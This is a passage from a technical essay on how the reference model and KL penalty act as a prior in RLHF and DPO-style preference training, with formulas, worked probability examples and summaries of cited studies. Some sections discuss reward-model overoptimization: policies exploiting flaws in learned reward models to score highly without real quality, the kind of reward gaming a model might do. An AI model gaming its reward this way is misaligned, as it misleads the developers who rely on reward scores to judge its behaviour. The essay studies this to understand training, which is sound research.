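| 0.24 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the policy gives B about 3% of the time. B becomes more likely than A only when β falls below 0.24, and at β = 0.1 the policy almost never gives A, although a quarter of people prefer it. A β of 0.19 would match the 75% preference for B, but only for this pair. If the reference policy had given both answers the same probability, the same β would make the policy give B more than 99% of the time.

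The probabilities of whole responses can differ much more. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. If B has 50 more tokens than A, and the reference policy gives each extra token a probability of about 37%, the log probabilities differ by 50. B then becomes more likely than A only when β is below 1.10/50 = 0.022. At β = 0.1, the policy would produce B less than once for every ten million billion times it produced A.

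*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives a related limit for tasks in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At the optimum, the log-odds of success are exactly 1/β higher than under the base model, so the success rate can grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β). For β = 0.05 that factor is about 485 million, which is more than enough for an answer that starts at 1% but far too small to close a gap of 50 in log probability, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

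### Why more comparisons do not raise the weight of the reward

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior matters less as comparisons accumulate. Under the KL penalty, more comparisons make the estimate of r(B) − r(A) more precise, but the formula still divides it by the same β, so the reward gains no weight relative to the reference model.

The next table shows this for the same example at β = 1, with ranges of two standard errors on either side of the true gap.

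| Comparisons of A and B | Estimated reward gap | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 to 1.56 | 1.9% to 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.05 to 1.14 | 2.8% to 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.094 to 1.103 | 2.93% to 2.95% |

The probability of B settles at 2.9%. By contrast, a Bayesian learner might start with 99-to-1 odds that 75% of people prefer A, rather than that 75% prefer B. Each comparison would add 0.55 on average to the log-odds for B. The learner would typically consider a majority for B more likely than not after about nine comparisons and be practically certain of it after 100.

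The short-answers chatbot also started at 99 to 1, and each vote against its prior changed the odds by a factor of 3. With a reward gap of ln 3, the KL-penalised formula changes the odds by a factor of 3^(1/β). The whole dataset has the same effect as one vote in that example at β = 1, and as ten votes at β = 0.1. Overturning odds of 99 to 1 takes 4.2 such votes, so β must be below 1/4.2, or about 0.24, for the dataset to overturn them.

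Pairs on which everyone agrees are an exception. No finite reward gap fits unanimous choices best, so further comparisons can keep raising the estimated gap. For the same reason, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, can move far from the reference policy when each pair has few labels. Developers can also lower β as they collect more comparisons, but the method doesn't do this by itself, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

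### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this effect an algorithmic bias, because it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. For two answers, let p_ref(B) be B's share of the reference policy's probability, and p_reward(B) the share that the reward alone would give it. The trained policy's share is then

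p(B) = p_ref(B) × p_reward(B) / (p_ref(A) × p_reward(A) + p_ref(B) × p_reward(B)).

In the example at β = 1, this is 0.0075/0.255, or 3%. The result matches people's preferences if β = 1 and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, which a pretrained model rarely does. Values of β below 1 add a separate bias towards the majority. At β = 0.1, an answer that 70% of people prefer gets more than 99% of the probability even if the reference policy favours neither answer.

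Other measures of distance from the same mathematical family, the f-divergences, don't remove the bias. With these, the best policy has the form

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × g((r(y) − c) / β),

where g depends on the measure and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference probability still multiplies the result. For the KL divergence, g is exponential. A chi-squared penalty that is equally strong for small departures has a linear g, which makes a lopsided reference policy harder to overcome. In the example, B would overtake A only at about a tenth of the β that suffices with the KL penalty.

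If the reference policy gives an answer no probability, the trained policy gives it none either, whatever its reward. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a preference virtually disappears from the model's answers. To see how common extreme reference probabilities are, they had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, both open models from Meta, write two responses to each prompt and calculated p_ref for each pair. For both models, most values were near 0 or 1. The reward models' preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

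They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, and if so, the histograms overstate the problem. Suppose a reference policy writes short answers half the time and long ones half the time. There are vastly more possible long answers, so each one is far less likely than a typical short one. But the formula also applies to the total probability of a group of answers with the same reward. If all long answers have a reward 1.10 higher than all short ones, the policy trained at β = 1 will write long answers 75% of the time, even though any particular short answer will still be far more likely than any particular long one.

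The 99 to 1 example therefore applies when the reference policy rarely gives any answer of a certain kind, as can happen with opinions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, which found that language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion.

### A penalty that ignores the reference model

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The policy maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the best policy is

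π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the KL optimum with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability. When A and B are the only answers, B gets exactly 75%. They prove that no other penalty of this general type matches preferences in this way, apart from additions that don't change the optimum.

Used alone, the bonus damaged the text. Perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B it rose only from 5.5 to 7.2, but one of that model's responses repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times. This probably happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible responses may not score nonsense low enough to exclude it. Penalizing departures from the reference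 model had helped prevent this.

The practical version brings the reference model back as a filter. A response gets the variety bonus if its reference probability is at least a threshold α, and the usual KL penalty otherwise. The table compares standard training with training at the α that gave the lowest mismatch in each setting. Mismatch is the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses.

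| Model | β | α | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 4.82 → 5.64 | 108 → 254 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 5.48 → 6.17 | 131 → 256 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 6.64 → 6.78 | 89 → 241 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 6.81 → 7.08 | 110 → 229 |

The mismatch fell by between 13% and 41%, but perplexity rose and responses became about twice as long or more. Despite the bonus for variety, responses also became less varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. The change in length also makes the drop in mismatch harder to interpret. If most responses are now about equally long, their probabilities will be less lopsided, which alone could reduce the mismatch.

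Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match people's preferences only on questions of opinion or taste. If 75% of raters choose the correct answer to a sum, the policy should give that answer every time.

### What the penalty protects against

The nonsense responses are a good argument for some reference model, since it contains information about sensible text that the reward model may lack. Without the penalty or a variety bonus, the policy with the highest average reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, so an answer preferred by a 51% majority is given every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even with a perfect reward. They cite research on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

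*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. If this works for language models, developers won't need a reference model to preserve variety, though they may still want one for other reasons.

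The most common of those reasons is that reward models make mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits them. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then trained policies to maximise the proxies' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. They fitted it with the formula

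gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at ln d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. A policy that moves far enough therefore ends up worse than the one it started from.

This supports staying fairly close to the reference model, but not necessarily using a penalty to do so. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. Stopping early also keeps the policy near its starting point, so it isn't neutral either.

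More feedback also reduces the need for caution. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons deserves more trust than one trained on 3,000, but the same β gives both models' scores the same weight.

Whether the penalty can limit the effect of a reward model's errors also depends on how extreme those errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true value plus error. If the two are independent and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β can raise true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

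For example, suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1,000 points too high. If a policy gives such responses 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.08, because the other 99% of its responses are unchanged. At β = 1, the penalty is less than 1% of the gain.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. The rewards for random and model-written text looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would reward unusually highly. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered only a small part of possible text, and real errors are probably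 not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works despite flawed reward models.

The reference model can also make training fail by being too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports tests outside language modelling. The researchers took a reference policy whose average action earned 60% of the best possible performance and made it more and more certain of that action. As its uncertainty approached zero, the penalty grew enormous and training became unstable. The average action stayed the same throughout, so excessive confidence was enough to cause the failure.

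### Training with a small penalty or none

According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course, developers doing early RLHF on language models chose a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β. The training program raised β when the policy moved too far from the reference model and lowered it when the policy stayed too close. With a fixed target, the policy ends up about equally far from the reference model whether the reward model is good or bad. Developers now mostly use a small constant β or, in many training runs for reasoning, no penalty at all.

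Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the training recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe he helped develop for training agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0. One reason for dropping the penalty is that these systems often learn from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct, and such rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores.

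A very small penalty has only a slight effect on performance in mathematics. *AGPO* (2026) compared β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy with one attempt was 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% respectively. With 256 attempts per problem, it was close to 77% for all three values. *AGPO* used β = 0, although performance declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps without a penalty.

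Another approach keeps the penalty but moves the reference point. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training with verifiable rewards tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the growing KL divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a method for longer training, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy itself. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the policy after k stages would be

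π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y) / β).

In the 99 to 1 example at β = 1, B would overtake A in the fifth stage. Resetting the reference increases the weight of the reward, as extra votes do in Bayesian inference, but without any new evidence. Resetting is fairly safe when a program checks the answers. When the reward comes from a model trained on the same comparisons throughout, resetting also increases the weight of that model's errors.

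Setting β to zero doesn't remove the starting model's influence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an objective without the penalty makes no reference to the base model, so training could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. But in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task caused substantial losses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can.

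The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model because it samples answers from the current policy and makes the better ones more likely. This tendency is a useful prior when several solutions are equally good.

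Human feedback is less useful when people prefer a kind of response, B, that the starting model rarely produces. If the model produces B 1% of the time and A otherwise, a batch of 16 samples has a 15% chance of containing B at least once. If B is a specific response with a probability of e^−50, training will practically never sample it, so no reward can reinforce it directly. The comparisons used in standard RLHF have a similar problem, because raters usually compare pairs of responses generated by the SFT model. With B at 1%, only about 2% of random pairs contain one A and one B, so 1,000 comparisons include about 20 such pairs.

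Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested how far training with verifiable rewards extends the range of questions a model can solve. They gave each model up to thousands of attempts per question and recorded which questions it solved at least once. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in every overall model comparison, although both were small for some models.

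Training still made the models much more reliable. On a difficult graph-colouring task, a ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

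These tests measure correct answers rather than preferences, and a question counts as lost if the model failed to solve it within a fixed number of attempts, even if it might have succeeded with more. The tests also show that the starting model doesn't determine the limit. When Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same dataset in two ways, reinforcement learning reduced the number of solvable questions on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased it on all six. Supervised fine-tuning can use example answers that the model would rarely have written itself.

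## Direct preference optimisation and its reference model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed direct preference optimisation (DPO) to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded comparisons and can raise the probability of a preferred response that the policy would almost never have produced. DPO still uses a reference policy, whose influence on the trained model can be much weaker or much stronger than the feedback justifies.

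### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and solve it for the reward, as Christian and colleagues later did to compare Gemma with Llama:

r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward. The first term is the implicit reward, which is positive for answers that have become more likely than under the reference policy. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward.

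Let w be the answer a rater chose and l the one the rater rejected. DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the average of

−ln σ(β × ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β × ln(π(l) / π_ref(l))).

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer w up and that of the rejected answer l down, with a strength proportional to σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so all implicit rewards start at 0 and this factor starts at ½ for every pair, even when the policy gives the rejected answer the higher probability. The factor shrinks as the implicit reward comes to favour the chosen answer.

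In the earlier example, the reference policy favours A over B at 99 to 1, but 75% of people prefer B. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is smallest when B's implicit reward is ln 3 higher than A's, so B ends up with the same probability as in RLHF.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the best policy is

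π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β).

The way developers collect comparisons can therefore cancel the reference policy. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy, then π_l equals π_ref. At β = 1, the policy then learns to imitate the chosen responses. At β = 0.5, the result is proportional to π_w²/π_ref, so of two responses that people choose equally often, the model is more likely to produce the one that was rarer under the reference policy.

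### Unanimous comparisons

If three raters compare A with B and all choose B, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap in B's favour grows. With enough training, B's probability therefore approaches 100%, whatever the value of β and however strongly the reference policy favoured A. By contrast, the short-answers chatbot, which also started at 99 to 1, still gave its prior belief a 79% probability after three votes against it.

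Unanimity is common when labels are few. If 75% of people prefer B, three raters will all agree 44% of the time, and in a dataset with one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. But in practice, a network has to fit many similar pairs, and conflicting labels among them limit how far it moves.

The KL penalty does little to limit the movement during training. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), DPO enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum, whereas RLHF applies the penalty throughout. DPO's loss also depends only on the recorded responses. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two correct answers to a question about printing speed. DPO lowered the log probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. This widened the gap between them, as the loss requires, but it also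 made the preferred answer far less likely and shifted its probability to responses that nobody had compared.

Azar and others identified the problem of unlimited gaps in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their general objective, which maximises the average of

Ψ(probability that y beats y′)

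minus the usual KL penalty. If Ψ converts a probability to log-odds, the objective is equivalent to RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model, and a response that always wins has an infinite reward. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Its loss for each comparison is

(ln(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l) / π_ref(l)) − 1/(2β))².

The gap now has a finite target of 1/(2β). If a share p of raters prefer B, the opposing labels balance at a gap of (p − ½)/β. The table shows the resulting probability of B in the 99 to 1 example at β = 0.1.

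| Share of labels for B | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 75% | 99.8% | 11% |
| 100% | approaches 100% | 60% |

In a small simulated test by Azar and others, DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But IPO's limit on how far feedback can move the policy from the reference policy is the same for three million labels as for three. At β = 0.1, even unanimous feedback can multiply the odds of B over A by at most e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy favours A by more than 148 to 1, A stays more likely than B under IPO even though everyone prefers B. β also has a different effect in the two methods, so a developer who switches from DPO to IPO without changing it strengthens the prior considerably.

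### Movement that stops short of the preferred answer

DPO can also leave the reference policy's ranking of two responses in place even when the implicit reward ranks them correctly. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a version of Mistral 7B on about 64,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the implicit reward was higher for the better response and how often the policy gave that response the higher probability. They also measured answer quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own.

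| β | Implicit reward ranks correctly | Policy ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

At β = 0.1, which two well-known training recipes had used, the model moved in the right direction on 72% of pairs, but its own probabilities still ranked only half of them correctly. This is because the policy prefers w only when the implicit reward gap exceeds the same threshold as in RLHF, β × ln(π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)). Some of these misrankings may be harmless, because longer responses have lower probabilities and may also be better. The last row shows that a better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing. At β = 0.005, the policy ranked the most pairs correctly but scored lower than at any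 other β, and a second model, Tulu 2 7B, degenerated completely.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe a "learning trap" for responses that are very rare under the reference policy. They argue that the reference term makes the loss treat a pair containing such a response as already learned, so the training signal vanishes. This can't happen at the start, because the factor σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) is ½ for every pair. It happens later, and how much it matters depends on β and on how strongly the reference policy prefers one response. In the 99 to 1 example at β = 0.1, the factor has only fallen to 0.39 when A and B become equally likely. If the reference policy instead favours A by 50 in log probability, the factor falls to 0.007 before they are equally likely, so training may well end first. If a quarter of the raters also prefer A, the implicit reward gap settles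 at 1.10 and never reaches the 5 needed to make B as likely as A.

### Three responses and one parameter

So far, we have assumed that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when it can't, DPO can fail in a different way, even with unlimited, accurate comparisons and perfect optimisation.

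Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, called middle, best and worst here. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

middle: e^θ, best: e^(−θ), worst: 1.

The reference policy, θ = 0, gives each response a probability of one third and has an average reward of 1. A negative θ favours the best response. The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but a different θ fits each type of pair, as shown here for β = 1.

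| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | θ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over worst | 1 | θ | 1 |
| Best over middle | 1 | −2θ | −0.5 |
| Best over worst | 2 | −θ | −2 |

No single θ fits all three pairs, so DPO produces a compromise weighted by how often each pair occurs. Gopalan and colleagues first used 50 comparisons of the middle response with the worst and 5 of each of the other two pairs. Fitting the middle-worst pair requires a positive θ, which raises the middle response but necessarily lowers the best one. They then used 10 comparisons of each pair.

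| Method | θ with counts of 50, 5 and 5 | Average reward | θ with equal counts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

With unequal counts, DPO gives the middle response 47% of the probability, the worst 32% and the best 21%. The best response comes last although it wins most of its comparisons against both of the others. Multiplying all the counts by a million would produce the same θ. IPO loses less because it changes the policy less, but it also reverses the order.

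The robot that had no feature for distance and learned to prefer low cups had the same problem. DPO can only learn rewards that some policy in the class can express relative to the reference policy. It finds the one closest to the true reward, and the mix of pairs in the data determines which one is closest. With a second parameter, the policy in this example could represent any probabilities for the three responses, and the pair counts would no longer matter. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids the reversal even with one parameter, because it searches for the best available policy rather than one that reproduces every reward gap. It can't lower the average reward, since staying at the reference policy incurs no KL penalty.

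Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to each response's implicit reward in the loss. Without restrictions, these numbers could account for all the feedback and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would leave RLHF's choice of policy unchanged, at least for small movements away from the reference. In the example, this requires the middle and best responses to have the same δ. With δ = 1.5 for both, δ = 0 for the worst response and θ = −0.5, the total rewards are exactly 1, 2 and 0, which fit every comparison whatever the counts.

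AuxDPO's repair is approximate. At β = 1, the value that reproduces the published DPO results, the exact optimum under the KL penalty is near θ = −1, with an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half as far, because its theory is accurate only when β is large.

A language model's billions of parameters make its policy class far less restrictive than this one, but the model still can't represent every combination of prompt and response independently. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was also significant when they trained only a small part of a network, as one would expect if a narrow policy class causes the problem. The tests don't show how often DPO reverses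 people's preferences in practice. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors.

### MaPPO's deliberate prior

Standard DPO maximises only the likelihood of the comparisons. Maximum a posteriori preference optimisation (MaPPO), which Lan and colleagues introduced, adds a prior based on the scores of an existing reward model. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss becomes

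−ln σ(r̂(w) − Δ × r̂(l)).

At Δ = 1, this is DPO. At Δ = 0.04, as in the printing example, the direct push against the rejected response almost disappears, since the reward model scores both answers highly. MaPPO raised the log probability of the preferred answer from −14.3 to −10.4, whereas DPO lowered it to −121.5. On held-out pairs with a Δ of at most 0.1, DPO made both responses less likely 76% of the time, compared with 23% for MaPPO. In a human evaluation of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 prompts, raters preferred the MaPPO version's answers to the DPO version's 59% of the time.

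The added term isn't strictly a prior, because its formula depends on which response the rater chose. It changes how much each comparison counts for or against the rejected response, so it's important to know what happens when the reward model is wrong.

Lan and colleagues tried a reward model that ranked near the bottom of a public leaderboard. MaPPO still raised the Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, from 43.5 to 48.4. With a better reward model, the score rose from 46.9 to 61.6. But in these experiments, the same reward model chose the winner of each pair and supplied Δ, so the prior could never contradict the feedback, even if it was wrong about quality.

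With human labels it could. Suppose a share p of raters prefer B, while the reward model scores A higher by d. For every label in favour of B, Δ is then −d, and the loss pushes the rejected response up instead of down. If both responses are a tiny fraction of what the model might write, and training affects their log probabilities equally and independently, the first training step changes the log-odds for B in proportion to

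p × (1 − d) − (1 − p) × (1 + d) = 2p − 1 − d.

A 75% majority therefore moves the model towards B only if d is below 0.5. At d = 0.6, the first step favours A, although three quarters of the raters chose B. More comparisons don't help, because each one carries the same coefficient. If negative values of Δ were set to zero, a 75% majority would move the model towards B at d = 0.6, but a 60% majority still would not. A developer who uses MaPPO with human labels should therefore check how often the reward model disagrees with those labels.

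### Losses without a reference policy

Other methods remove the reference policy from the loss. Raheja and Pochhi describe two of them. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average log probability per token as the reward:

−ln σ(c × ln π(w)/|w| − c × ln π(l)/|l| − m),

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the responses, c is a scale and m is a margin by which the chosen response should win. (The paper writes β for c, but no KL penalty is involved.) Dividing by length keeps a response from looking worse merely for being longer.

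If A and B are single tokens, c = 1 and m = 0, the optimum in the 99 to 1 example gives B a probability of exactly 75%, whatever the starting model preferred. A margin of 1 raises this to 86%. SimPO also starts with a stronger push towards B than DPO does. With no margin, its factor for a label in favour of B starts at 0.99, compared with 0.5 in DPO, because SimPO gives the largest updates to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly.

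Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a term that raises their odds relative to the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen responses keeps the text sensible, as the reference policy does in DPO. ORPO thus replaces one prior with another, and it still starts from a pretrained model, whose tendencies can persist if training is short.

The evidence is mixed on whether keeping or dropping the reference model works better. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping the reference policy from DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety, the objective that Xiao and colleagues used to match people's preferences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this version didn't beat DPO with a well-chosen β. DPO with that β also beat ORPO, which had been reported to outperform it. When Lan and colleagues compared methods on the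 Qwen model, SimPO scored 64.2 on Arena-Hard and DPO 45.5, but on AlpacaEval 2 SimPO scored 25.2 and DPO 32.0. They ran DPO at β = 0.1, which may have been too high for this model too.

### Which model should be the reference

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the compared responses as the reference policy, if it is available. If not, they train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses. This brings the reference closer to the data, but it uses the same feedback twice. If 75% of the chosen responses are B, the new reference policy gives B odds of 3 to 1, and DPO at β = 1 multiplies those odds by 3, to 9 to 1. The final policy then produces B 90% of the time, although only 75% of people prefer it.

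A more capable model can also serve as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried two such models and found that a stronger reference improved DPO only when it was similar to the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a good prior for another model.

Cha and Cho focus on whether the reference policy still produces rare but desirable behaviour. Developers often distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, then use the smaller model as the reference. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and lose rare behaviour. Under a KL penalty, the policy then seldom samples the lost behaviour and is penalised heavily for returning to it.

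To test this, they built an artificial distribution with eight clusters and chose one as the target. One procedure trained a six-cluster model towards the target and then distilled it to three or four clusters, while the other distilled first. Over 20 runs for each setting, the first procedure produced higher and less variable rewards under both reinforcement learning and DPO. Longer reinforcement learning did not make up for distilling first. The pattern was similar in small language models, where a 360-million-parameter model was distilled into a 135-million-parameter one.

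These results support feedback training before distillation, but they don't isolate the effect of the reference policy. In the first procedure, the model that learned from feedback was also larger, so it may have done better partly because of its size. A cleaner test would train the same small model twice, once with each reference policy.

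## Experiments in which preference data contradict earlier training

The formulas for RLHF and DPO describe the model that training would reach if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. Researchers can test whether feedback overcomes a prior in practice by training a model to answer one way, giving it comparisons that favour the opposite, and measuring its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with opinions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

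### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

The experiments used four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), which were fine-tuned on one of two datasets. One dataset was about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The other was about 47,000 synthetic instruction-following examples from Alpaca.

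To measure opinions, the researchers took questions from PRISM, removed the purely factual ones, and sampled 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

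Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point but the share of supportive answers by 15. These changes matched the datasets, since among the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Most of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals, so a developer who chose the dataset for its realistic conversations would also get GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides.

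The researchers then trained these models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 comparisons each. They used DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. They conclude that the stances barely moved, but some of their UltraFeedback figures show larger shifts. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 1 to 7 points with DPO, 5 to 20 with PPO and 11 to 27 with SimPO. The largest of these changes exceeds Alpaca's effect on immigration.

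A stance might survive preference training for two reasons. The prior from supervised fine-tuning may be too strong for the comparisons to overcome, which would be override. Or the comparisons may carry little information about values, in which case keeping the earlier stance is consistent with the feedback. Bhatia and colleagues favour the second explanation for the standard datasets. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, choosing one adds nothing to the log-odds for opposing it, no matter how many such pairs there are.

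### Comparisons between opposite stances

To test this, they took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting answer always won and one in which the opposing answer always won. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that took the winning stance, calculated from the paper's results for each of the 11 topics.

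| Starting model | Winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
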